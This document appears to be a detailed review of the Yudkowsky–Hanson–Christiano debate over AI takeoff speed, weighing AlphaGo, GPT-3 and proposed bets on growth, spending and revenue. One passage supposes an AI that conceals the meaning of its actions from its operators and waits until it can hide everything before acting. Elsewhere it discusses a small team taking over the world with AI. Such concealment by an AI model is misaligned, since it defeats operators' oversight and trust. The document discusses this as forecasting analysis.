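The two piles differ by 0.2% in k and are hard to tell apart at first, but one dies out and the other explodes. For AI, k would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Progress can sustain itself if k is above 1, but depends on people continuing to add improvements if k is below 1. In 2021 Yudkowsky used the values 0.999 and 1.001 in reply to Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order, but thought the mediocre AI might come only a month or even an hour earlier.

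The reactor also shows how a system can give warning as it nears a threshold. When k is below 1, the reactor multiplies a steady trickle of outside neutrons by 1/(1 − k). The multiplier is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, which is why the radiation levelled off higher each time Fermi's team moved the rod. If k rises slowly in AI research, people should likewise see their own efforts produce more and more progress before the process can run without them. They would get little warning if one discovery took k from 0.9 to 1.1.

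The value of k does not determine the speed by itself either. Yudkowsky pointed out in another post that a sphere of plutonium with the same k of 1.0006 can double its output in a tenth of a second. Fermi's pile took two minutes to double because it relied partly on neutrons that emerge after a delay. Forecasting the length of a takeoff would likewise require knowing how long each round of improvement takes, as well as how many further improvements it leads to.

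Fermi could calculate the threshold, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable. One reader of the post thought that Hanson, whose model at least gave a definite prediction, was more like Fermi. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI cannot make the same improvement twice, so its progress would not follow a smooth, calculable curve as the reactor's did. Hanson doubted that the feedback would be strong enough for one project to take over the world. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it only about a million times, which he considered nowhere near enough. He saw no sign of so many powerful insights in AI research, where he mostly found variations on a few old ideas.

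Yudkowsky thought that more hardware, as well as feedback, could speed up an AI's progress. An AI improving slowly on a thousand processors might rent far more of them, or break into poorly defended computers across the internet. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster at finding improvements, but that this could still be enough to push it over the threshold.

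### Why the preceding years could look ordinary

None of these arguments gives a growth rate for the decade before takeoff. In his 2021 comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky explained why he expected that decade to look fairly normal. He thought world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and would leave that trend permanently only when an AI could build advanced technology without depending on the rest of the economy.

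Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale, with no profitable predecessor. An almost critical pile existed an hour before Fermi's became critical, but it was useless as a power station. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not slightly slower aeroplanes. Yudkowsky also knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and reached 10% of Amazon's value. These examples are about single inventions and companies, though, while Christiano's competition argument is about industries. Yudkowsky conceded that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their most important technology.

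Regulation could also keep useful inventions out of the GDP figures. Yudkowsky noted that people could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly change when patients received it. An AI that could build houses would still need permission to build them. He thought most of the delay in adopting new technology came from laws and institutions, which better AI would not automatically improve.

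Finally, a gradual increase in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide all of it might act at once. Someone looking back could find that the AI's ability to conceal things had grown smoothly, but nobody would have seen the change in its behaviour coming.

Defenders of this position compare it to predicting that people would one day send a probe to the Moon. Physicists could show that this was possible long before anyone could say when it would happen or what rockets would be able to do in five years. The defenders say Yudkowsky could likewise be confident about where AI was heading without knowing more than anyone else about what would happen in the next year.

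The comparison supports the claim that machines can far surpass humans, but Hanson already agreed in 2008 that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the path, which includes the speed of takeoff. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Yudkowsky needs the threshold argument to justify that higher figure, because predicting the end state doesn't establish how suddenly AI would reach it.

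Yudkowsky did rule out some paths. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (3 December 2008), he wrote that he did not expect an AI to improve itself rapidly from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Nor did he expect programmers to be able to push an AI past that level while it kept improving smoothly, with no intelligence explosion. He also ruled out an economy of specialised AIs that traded skills and grew together, each excellent in its own field but none more capable overall than a person. He said that if researchers did push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, that would count against him to some degree. He gave no dates or probabilities, but these statements were more specific than "AI go FOOM".

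### Earning credit without an opponent

In their 2021 comment thread, Yudkowsky argued that Christiano could earn credit for the five-year forecast Yudkowsky wanted from him even without an opponent. Yudkowsky said that he himself knew more macroeconomics than most people in the effective altruism movement, so he could publish claims that contradicted popular opinion there and get credit later, even if nobody argued with him. In his view, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei had both earned a reputation for foresight without him as an opponent. Hassabis had predicted that deep learning would work and that he could master Go, and Amodei had predicted that making language models larger would keep improving results. Yudkowsky was trying to write his own five-year forecast for a world that starts to end in 2025, which his model did not exclude, but he said that tiredness had held him back.

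Publishing predictions would have left a record, but the proposal suited bold forecasters better than Christiano, who replied that most of his differences with Yudkowsky were modest. If he gave a trend a 90% chance of continuing and it continued, readers could not tell how much credit he deserved without an opponent's probability for the same outcome, which they would need to calculate a likelihood ratio.

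Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky's view might yield no distinctive predictions about the next few years, but he objected to combining that position with the claim that events such as AlphaGo kept proving gradualists wrong. If AlphaGo was evidence for Yudkowsky's view, the two views must have given it different probabilities, and they should do the same for some future events.

Yudkowsky answered that once people know the outcome, they can always find some measure that changed smoothly, but that gradualists had been surprised at the time. Christiano thought this should make the disagreement easier to test. If Yudkowsky believed that trends that look smooth in advance often break, he should give a lower probability than a gradualist to any particular trend continuing. His claim that gradualists were surprised can also be checked by comparing what people wrote before AlphaGo with how it performed.

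## Whether AlphaGo and GPT-3 vindicated either side of the 2008 debate

On Metaculus, a site that collects public forecasts, the median user gave about a 30% chance that an AI would beat a top human Go player in 2016. This rose to 90% after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, users gave it a 64% chance of winning, and it won 4–1. Metaculus users generally leaned towards the gradualist view, so gradualists seem to have been surprised, though not astonished. The 30% may overstate their foresight, because DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

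In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky made many claims about how AI would develop, mostly without probabilities or deadlines. Anyone who scores those claims today has to decide which ones mattered and what would have counted as failure, while already knowing what happened. This is closer to retrodiction than to settling a bet, and the results depend heavily on who does the scoring.

### What the two men wrote

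Hanson's clearest mistake concerned Cyc, a project led by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand in a logical language. In a post of 1 December 2008, Hanson defended Lenat's view that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He expected that serious AI projects would import Cyc's facts if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. In the discussion of the post, he said AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use random human writings.

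Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the world. He suggested replacing every English word in an AI's memory with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc might be able to count and do little else.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text and needed nothing from Cyc. Other serious projects did not import Cyc's facts either, though a defender of Hanson could say that an AI able to use Cyc was feasible all along and nobody bothered to build one. Hanson had already softened his position slightly by 2011, when he allowed that Cyc might contain too little information or store it in the wrong form.

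Hanson also thought human brain emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before hand-coded AI than after it. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), noted that machine learning had since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's position less relevant. Yudkowsky had expected AI to come first, but the evidence in his favour is weak because Hanson's odds were close to even. If Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky 70%, AI arriving first would provide only 0.64 bits of evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

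Hanson did better on whether AI projects would share their work. In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that AI designs were too varied for one system to use what another had learned. He said that even two AIs of the same design, each seeing an apple for the first time, would end up with thoughts "effectively written in a different language". Improvements would therefore stay with the project that made them, helping one AI pull ahead of the rest. Hanson replied that most new technologies start out in many forms and then converge on a standard one, which makes sharing easier.

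*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a claim-by-claim review of the debate, gave this point to Hanson. Most leading AI systems by then used the same design, the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. Developers also routinely built new systems on parts of old ones. Some readers disagreed about learned content, because companies still trained most new language models from scratch. Averaging the internal numbers of two models can combine what they have learned, but usually only if they shared the early part of their training. Hanson was clearly right that methods would spread between projects. His case on learned content is weaker, though hobbyists were already training small models on GPT-4's answers, a way of sharing content that neither man had described.

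The two also disagreed about how many insights AI would need and how many people would build it. In November 2008 Hanson wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky said in the 2011 debate that about ten insights might separate existing AI from human-level AI, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He also expected a small group to build it. According to Christiano, probably fewer than ten people built GPT-3, depending on how one counts infrastructure work. OpenAI listed almost 300 contributors to GPT-4. In 2022 Christiano wrote that nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, less plausible than it had during the debate.

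Critics often add that Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, the technology behind both AlphaGo and GPT-3. According to Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky's posts at the time favoured mathematically elegant methods based on probability. How far he rejected neural networks is open to interpretation. One critic who had quoted the 2008 posts against him later edited the criticism to separate what Yudkowsky had written from what the critic took him to mean.

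### AlphaGo Zero and Hanson's reply

After the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky suggested that truly superhuman play might look to human experts like an even game until the machine won. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this suggestion.

Yudkowsky said that the progress in Go confirmed his side of the 2008 debate. Hanson answered that a small team can easily make a large advance in a single product, but that progress across a whole nation is steadier because it adds up the work of many teams. He thought human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a Go program's. As evidence that would change his mind, he asked for a formal dataset of software projects showing that some kind of AI program combined unusually large jumps with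 unusually broad economic uses. This was a reasonable request, and such a dataset would have moved the argument beyond a single famous example.

DeepMind published a stronger example in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from games between human experts and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, started with only the rules, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

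Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero fit his picture of AI much better than Hanson's. As he understood Hanson, the importance of knowledge accumulated over centuries was supposed to prevent rapid gains, yet AlphaGo Zero used none of what people had learned about Go and played better as a result. On that view, one laboratory was also not supposed to get far ahead of a market full of companies selling specialised parts, but DeepMind had. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

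Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool of a familiar kind. Computer scientists already had simple, general methods that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Together these had not produced human-level AI, and he doubted that one more would. He said the best evidence would be the complexity of the most capable and broadest systems. He also repeated an estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

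Hanson was right that Go is a narrow test, with fixed rules, no hidden information and unlimited practice games. But several readers thought he was treating weak evidence as no evidence. Earlier game programs had contained a lot of game-specific knowledge, and AlphaGo Zero had replaced almost all of it with a general learning method. Someone who expected complexity to be necessary should have been at least a little more surprised by this than someone who did not.

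It is hard to say how much more, because Yudkowsky was surprised too. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He explained that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. This can be a good defence. If Yudkowsky's theory had given such fast progress a 5% chance and Hanson's 1%, the result would favour Yudkowsky's by 5:1, or about 2.3 bits of evidence, even though he would have bet against it. But nobody recorded either number. If the figures had been 5% and 4%, AlphaGo would have provided only about a third of a bit.

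### How far ahead of the trend it was

In September 2021, Christiano tried to measure how surprising the Go programs should have been. He used a graph from before AlphaGo that showed Go programs improving by about one stone a year since 1980. Stones are the unit of handicap in Go, and the weaker player places them on the board before the game.

The best programs of 2012 played at a strong amateur level. By DeepMind's figures, the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from more computing power during play. Those figures put AlphaGo roughly on trend. AlphaGo Zero, which the chat participants called AlphaZero, the name of its successor, then gained about eight more stones. Christiano concluded that it was seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and that computing power explained about three of those stones.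 He called this about six years ahead of schedule, but granted only about five because the ratings probably exaggerated the lead.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system based on game results. He worried that someone had looked back and tried different measures until one made AlphaGo seem predictable. To him, going from a strong amateur to the top of the professional ranks in four years was an enormous leap. He also suspected that the earlier programs had earned their amateur ranks under favourable conditions, such as particular time limits.

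Christiano explained that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo, equal to one handicap stone between amateurs, and Yudkowsky accepted this. DeepMind put the difference at 230 points, so the stronger player should score about 79%. Christiano pointed out that the trend graph dated from 2014, so nobody could have chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

But when he redid the calculation in Elo, about two and a half hours after his first attempt, the lead grew:

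| | In stones | In Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier progress per year | about 1 | about 200 |
| Gain from 2012 to AlphaGo Zero | 12–13 | about 3,200 |
| Lead over the trend | 7–10 years | 11 years |
| Lead after adjustments | 5–6 years | 7–9 years |

The gain of 3,200 points would have taken 16 years at the old rate, but it took five. Christiano subtracted at least two years from this 11-year lead for better hardware, and a little more because self-play ratings tend to exaggerate differences between very strong programs. This suggested a lead of seven to nine years. He settled on ten years as his overall best guess, and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

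The estimated lead is sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. Using 230 Elo points a year (one stone a year at 230 points a stone) instead of 200 reduces the unadjusted lead from 11 years to about nine. The Elo gap is also too large to measure directly. Taken literally, it implies that the 2012 program would score about one point in 100 million games against AlphaGo Zero, so the figure depends on a chain of comparisons between programs of intermediate strength.

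The age of the graph rebuts Yudkowsky's charge that someone had picked the trend in hindsight. The wider worry about hindsight remains, because Christiano still chose the adjustments in 2021. But he ended up with a larger jump than he started with, which someone trying to make AlphaGo look predictable would hardly have done. Ten years is the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted in its survey of technologies, although this one built up over several programs.

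Christiano explained the jump by saying that very few people had worked on computer Go before DeepMind, which put far more engineering effort into AlphaGo than anyone had put into an earlier Go program. This fitted his general view that progress is smooth only where many people are already competing. The explanation is plausible, but it means that AlphaGo could not have refuted his view and so cannot support it much either.

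### GPT-3 and later language models

GPT-3 is a better test of Hanson's objection about narrow tools. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, and it could then translate, answer questions and write simple programs. OpenAI kept much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but spent roughly a hundred times as much. GPT-3 was the kind of result that one of Hanson's readers had described after AlphaGo Zero. He had written that a long series of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would push him strongly towards Yudkowsky's view.

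In 2021 Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that Hanson had not thought anything like GPT-3 should exist, because Hanson expected AIs to need separate training for each field. Yudkowsky remembered arguing that people can design cars without a part of the brain for designing cars. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but did not find this argument. Yudkowsky had written that an AI able to match people at biology research would have to be able to learn many other jobs. But that claim is about breadth, and an AI could be broad without having a simple design.

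GPT-3 also supports part of Hanson's case. He had said powerful AI would depend on the vast store of knowledge people have built up, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game less orderly than Go, also started by learning from human games. Hanson seems to have been right that AI would need this content, though wrong that people would have to organise it first. Yudkowsky was right that a general design could do the learning, but the design had to learn from the "accumulated skills" that he called "crap" in his 2017 post.

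The evidence on computing power is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view. In December 2008 he roughly estimated that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. Between 2012 and 2020 the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, 44-fold over the same period. The review concluded that anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found this decade extremely surprising.

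Some readers defended Yudkowsky. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from reading the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer than from receiving a shipment of modern chips. Another replied that AlexNet had combined existing methods, and that its novelty was running them on powerful graphics processors. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that recent results had needed so much computing power because of the limits of the researchers, not because of a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, and no amount of spending could disprove a claim about what an ideal programmer could do with an old desktop, but the claim was a poor guide to how the field wouldproceed.

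Yudkowsky also changed his mind on a point more important to takeoff, saying in 2021 that systems had begun to generalise with much simpler designs than he had expected, and that they improved quickly when developers added computing power. An AI might therefore reach or pass human ability without recursive self-improvement. He thought this made it more plausible that AI would stay at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" for a while before a fast takeoff began. He counted GPT-3 as evidence for his side against Hanson, but it had also moved him some way towards the gradualists' account of the years before takeoff.

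By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for international limits on large clusters of AI chips. The reviewer took this as a sign that he now thought computing power mattered more, since such limits would push researchers to look for better algorithms. It could equally mean that he thought chips were the easiest thing to control. Hanson remained calm about where AI was heading. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on his university website, includes an August 2023 article headlined "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". Whether people should fear AI is a separate question from which man described its development better. One reader of the review divided the credit for describing it in a way that seems about right, giving Yudkowsky the advantage on how soon powerful AI would come and how general its designs would be, and Hanson the advantage on the importance of computing power, heavy investment and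 large projects that sell their products to the world.

### The quarrel over track records

Yudkowsky's claim to have come out ahead of Hanson led to a public quarrel in 2022. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forecasting enthusiast writing as Jotto compared him to a pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says that nobody can predict when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto wanted forecasters to register their predictions in advance, state them clearly enough that everyone would agree on the outcome, give probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck or selective reporting.

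By that standard, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a track record from 2008. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the standard was too narrow. People judge the chemist Linus Pauling by his discoveries and by his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, although neither was a list of probabilities. Bensinger agreed that numbers would have been useful, since "unlikely" could mean 30% or 0.1%. But he guessed that a hundred forecasts of scores on narrow AI tests would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about general AI.

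That June, in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should be wary of relying on Yudkowsky's judgement because his record was "at best fairly mixed". Some of the examples came from before the debate with Hanson, including Yudkowsky's early warning that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and his expectation that his own team could build general AI before 2010. Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would advance in sudden, local jumps without needing much computing power.

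Jotto shared the criticism approvingly. Bensinger objected that it was a double standard to count vague failures against Yudkowsky but not equally vague successes in his favour. Jotto answered that anyone may point out a pundit's apparent mistakes, even when nobody can score them formally. Both were partly right. Pointing out errors is a fair reply to someone who boasts of foresight, but working out how often that person is wrong requires counting the successes too.

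Garfinkel had said openly that the examples were chosen to show Yudkowsky's mistakes. Garfinkel later regretted not explaining how they had been found, which readers needed to know to judge how representative they were. Garfinkel also said that a second version of the post would either drop the general claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defend it more fully.

During the argument, one commenter challenged Bensinger to name one time Yudkowsky had admitted that a specific prediction was wrong. Bensinger quoted the line about losing money on AlphaGo, and the commenter withdrew the accusation. The bet had committed Yudkowsky to a definite prediction that could be proved wrong, which his 2008 essays seldom did.

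Bensinger and Yudkowsky believed that nobody could forecast progress in machine learning very precisely. Bensinger said it would "genuinely update us a bunch" if someone did so extremely well for several years.

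## Proposed bets on growth, spending and revenue

Statistical agencies publish figures for economic growth and companies publish their revenue, so bets on such figures should have been easier to settle than arguments about AlphaGo. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed at least six of these bets in 2021 and early 2022 but agreed to none. Some outcomes are now clear, and they do not all favour the same side.

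### World output

Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. Yudkowsky could win a bet against this only as the world ended, so towards the end of their September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) considered a milder version, in which world output would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended the world.

Christiano thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard, and suggested only one route, in which someone flooded Twitter with persuasive AI-written posts until governments allowed more housebuilding. He also wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, in which 10% growth might follow a year of none. This was sensible, since world output shrank by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021. Yudkowsky said that 10% growth was possible under his model, but that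 growth clearly driven by AI would sound much more like Christiano's model. They agreed that they should work out the terms at some point.

Christiano returned to the idea in the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He offered to bet on fast growth before 2045, and one threshold he considered was four years of 10% growth, which would raise output by 46%. So that Yudkowsky could collect before the end, Christiano suggested paying him if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that such conditions were rather arbitrary, and the two men never settled on any.

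ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. That adds up to about 10% over three years, while the milder bet required 10% in a single year. The two men would also have needed to choose a measure, because the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) includes separate figures that weight countries by market exchange rates.

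Both views allowed these results. Christiano had not said that growth would accelerate by 2026, and Yudkowsky expected it to stay on trend. One reader who leaned towards Christiano predicted that in 2026 AI systems would do at least half the work that human programmers did in 2019, and expected world output to be close to its trend line.

However, ordinary growth will count against Christiano if takeoff comes soon. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2029. For Christiano to be right, output would have to double over some four-year period ending by then, and the latest such period began in January 2025. With growth of 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, output would need to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. If takeoff is still twenty years away, the growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are almost no evidence about which of them is right.

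### Spending on one model

Christiano and colleagues record Yudkowsky saying that an investment of more than $50 billion in one model would begin to make him think he was living in Christiano's world, and that $10 trillion would do so much more strongly. He was cautious about the lower figure because a large company could simply decide to spend that much years before the end of the world. He could also imagine an impressive mathematical result persuading Jeff Bezos to put $50 billion into a new model, which then ended the world. In that case, the spending would fit Yudkowsky's own story.

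Christiano did not accept that the higher figure described his view. He expected people to face the danger of losing control of AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on training a single model. He preferred to bet on smaller training runs, and assumed that he gave runs costing $1 billion a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did. They did not exchange probabilities on this either.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, so Christiano would probably have won the smaller bet if Yudkowsky had taken the other side.

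It is harder to say how close anyone is to $50 billion, partly because "invested in a model" could mean several things. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, over four times Yudkowsky's lower figure. But that money pays for buildings and equipment that will be used to train many models and serve customers for years, and some of it has nothing to do with AI.

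Suppose a company builds a $50 billion data centre that lasts five years, and uses all of it for three months to train one model. The model reaches Yudkowsky's threshold if the cost of the whole data centre counts, but it cost only $2.5 billion if just those three months count. A bet would have needed to specify which cost to use.

The $10 trillion figure is still far away by any definition. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on everything they build. At that rate, they would take over thirteen years to spend $10 trillion.

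Total spending also matters to Christiano's argument because it affects how easily one company can pull ahead. In the September chat, Yudkowsky asked him why he kept talking about trillions, when hundreds of billions invested in computing equipment by many companies might be enough to stop any of them getting far ahead. Christiano agreed that pulling ahead in an industry of that size is hard, though still possible. The industry has now reached that size, so he can no longer explain a sudden leap by one company as he explained AlphaGo, by saying that hardly anyone had been trying.

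He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if the world had spent a total of $100 billion on research and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. Spending has risen quickly but less abruptly than that. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending will have roughly tripled in two years.

### Income from coding assistants

A month before the September chat, OpenAI had released a test version of Codex, a language model trained to write computer programs. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a radically better demonstration than earlier coding assistants but still not useful. He guessed that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year.

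Yudkowsky offered to consider betting on "literally anything else but" this forecast, which was one of the most precise in the debate. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would be above or below some figure. Big jumps in value would surprise him, but he did not expect to be more surprised than Yudkowsky if a product failed to make money.

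Yudkowsky then proposed that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential curve, and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier". Christiano thought this might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers take time to adopt a new tool even if its abilities improve suddenly. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep a company's income low even if its product became far more valuable. They did not find a way to measure jumpiness.

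If the starting point had been $10 million in 2022, Christiano's forecast would have put Codex's revenue at $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026. Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year by November 2025, six months after its general release. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, announced the same milestone that month. Each product was earning at more than ten times the 2025 forecast for Codex, though the two figures overlap because Cursor pays for other companies' models, including Anthropic's.

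Yudkowsky would have won a bet on "anything else", and probably a bet that income would exceed Christiano's figure. He had also said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. This outcome is some evidence for his view, although a forecaster who offers to take every other possibility commits to very little.

It's less clear who would have won the bet on smoothness. Claude Code went from no revenue to $1 billion a year in under a year, which looks like a jump, but the industry had been growing for longer. GitHub began charging for Copilot, its Codex-based assistant, in 2022. In 2024, Microsoft's chief executive said Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it. Christiano had predicted that people would use poor coding assistants first, then slightly better ones, and that these would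 speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff. That description holds up well, though he was wrong about the pace by a wide margin.

Christiano made a similar guess about machine translation in the 2021 comment thread. He put its value at about $100 million a year and expected that figure to grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year. Yudkowsky thought the number of users could jump sharply, but he doubted that any company could charge high prices. He asked whether Christiano expected the number of users to grow gradually too, and Christiano replied that users were even harder to count than revenue. The forecast would be difficult to settle now because many people translate text with general-purpose chatbots, whose providers do not charge separately for translation.

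### Nvidia's markup

The proposal about Nvidia came from an argument over computer chips. Nvidia makes the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use to train most AI models. Christiano thought Google's AI chips were about as good or slightly worse, and that Nvidia sold its GPUs at ten times what they cost because it was so far ahead of its competitors. Yudkowsky asked how a company could keep that lead if markets worked as Christiano described.

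Christiano answered that the lead had not been worth much, since Nvidia had sold few GPUs for anything except games. He guessed it would not last. As competitors entered the market, he expected the markup to shrink, computing to become cheaper, and Nvidia's shares to fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost one version of this bet with his own money. Over the previous year he had mostly held other semiconductor companies instead of Nvidia, and they had risen 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He said this made him like the bet more for the next year.

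Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, so he could not take the other side of a bet. He thought readers should be impressed if Christiano named the comparison companies in advance and then beat the market. Christiano offered to use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Yudkowsky replied that comparing two shares is very noisy, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could decide this comparison. They did not set a deadline.

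Christiano was badly wrong. Between mid-September 2021 and the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times. According to Nvidia's accounts, its gross margin rose from 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% in the year that ended in January 2025, which means it went from charging about 2.9 times what its products cost to make to charging four times as much. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they do not show whether the markup on AI chips was ever tenfold, but they give no sign that competitors had eroded it.

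Christiano's mistaken forecast about Nvidia's shares matters to the takeoff debate because it came from the same reasoning as his view of takeoff. He expected large profits to attract competitors who would quickly close the gap. The profits became enormous, and Nvidia was still ahead years later. Nvidia is only one company, and selling chips is different from inventing a better AI, but the case shows that a leader can keep an advantage for years while others spend heavily to catch up. Yudkowsky can't claim the result as a successful prediction, because he didn't make an opposing forecast. Christiano had told him he was welcome to make one, but that if he didn't, he could not say afterwards that reality had proved him right.

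### Chatbots and self-driving cars

In the comment thread, Yudkowsky said he would not be especially surprised if romantic chatbots suddenly found a much larger market. Christiano expected them to spread at the speed of social change, which could differ a lot between countries. He said he would be pretty surprised if they earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion.

Yudkowsky leaned the other way, but he had not looked into self-driving cars much and wanted a different comparison. He thought chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI had "freedom of the road". He worried that a restricted use of existing technology, such as a new city built around self-driving cars, could bring in $10 billion without any real advance. He also said romantic chatbots might, for all he knew, already have passed $1 billion in China. Christiano did not know what "freedom of the road" meant,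 and suggested counting the revenue of taxi services like Waymo's and of self-driving lorries. The conversation ended there, without either of them giving odds.

Neither industry seems to have been near its threshold by the end of 2025. In mid-2025, the research firm Appfigures estimated that companion apps would earn about $120 million from app stores that year, not counting sales through websites. Waymo reported giving more than 14 million rides in 2025. At an assumed $20 a ride, that is about $280 million in revenue, and reaching $10 billion would take 500 million rides.

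Each industry would therefore have needed to grow many times over to settle the question. Even then, the result would mostly show which man understood regulation and dating better. It would have some bearing on takeoff, because Yudkowsky thought governments would hold back physical uses of AI much more than software. When Christiano asked what the world might look like in ten years without powerful general AI, Yudkowsky mentioned self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and romantic chatbots as a $100 billion industry. If companion apps earned $120 million in 2025, their revenue would have to more than triple every year to reach $100 billion by 2031.

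### Programmers' pay

Yudkowsky also said that very high pay for ordinary programmers would make the world look more like the one Christiano described. In September 2021 he set the figure at $20 million a year for a fairly good programmer. When he listed his proposals again in 2022, he changed it to $10 million for an average programmer "at the level of" a particular person. Christiano said he did not know how good that person was.

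Neither of them explained the link to takeoff in detail, but a plausible one is that high pay for programmers would suggest a long period in which people and AI worked together and the economy grew quickly. Companies might compete for programmers with enormous salaries if AI made each one hundreds of times more productive but still needed their direction, whereas pay would be more likely to fall if AI could do the work alone.

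Christiano did not expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million, so there was nothing to bet on. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of software developers at about $133,000 in May 2024. A few leading AI researchers have received offers far above $10 million, but they are not ordinary programmers. Both men expected ordinary programmers' pay to stay on its usual scale, so the median does not support either view.

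### Heavy investment and ordinary growth

When Yudkowsky asked in the September chat what would happen before a takeoff, Christiano described Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip-makers expanding massively and bidding up the price of their inputs, and investors putting a significant fraction of world output into AI. He guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and that the total would rise to trillions. Yudkowsky said that all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and hoped they could find something earlier to bet on.

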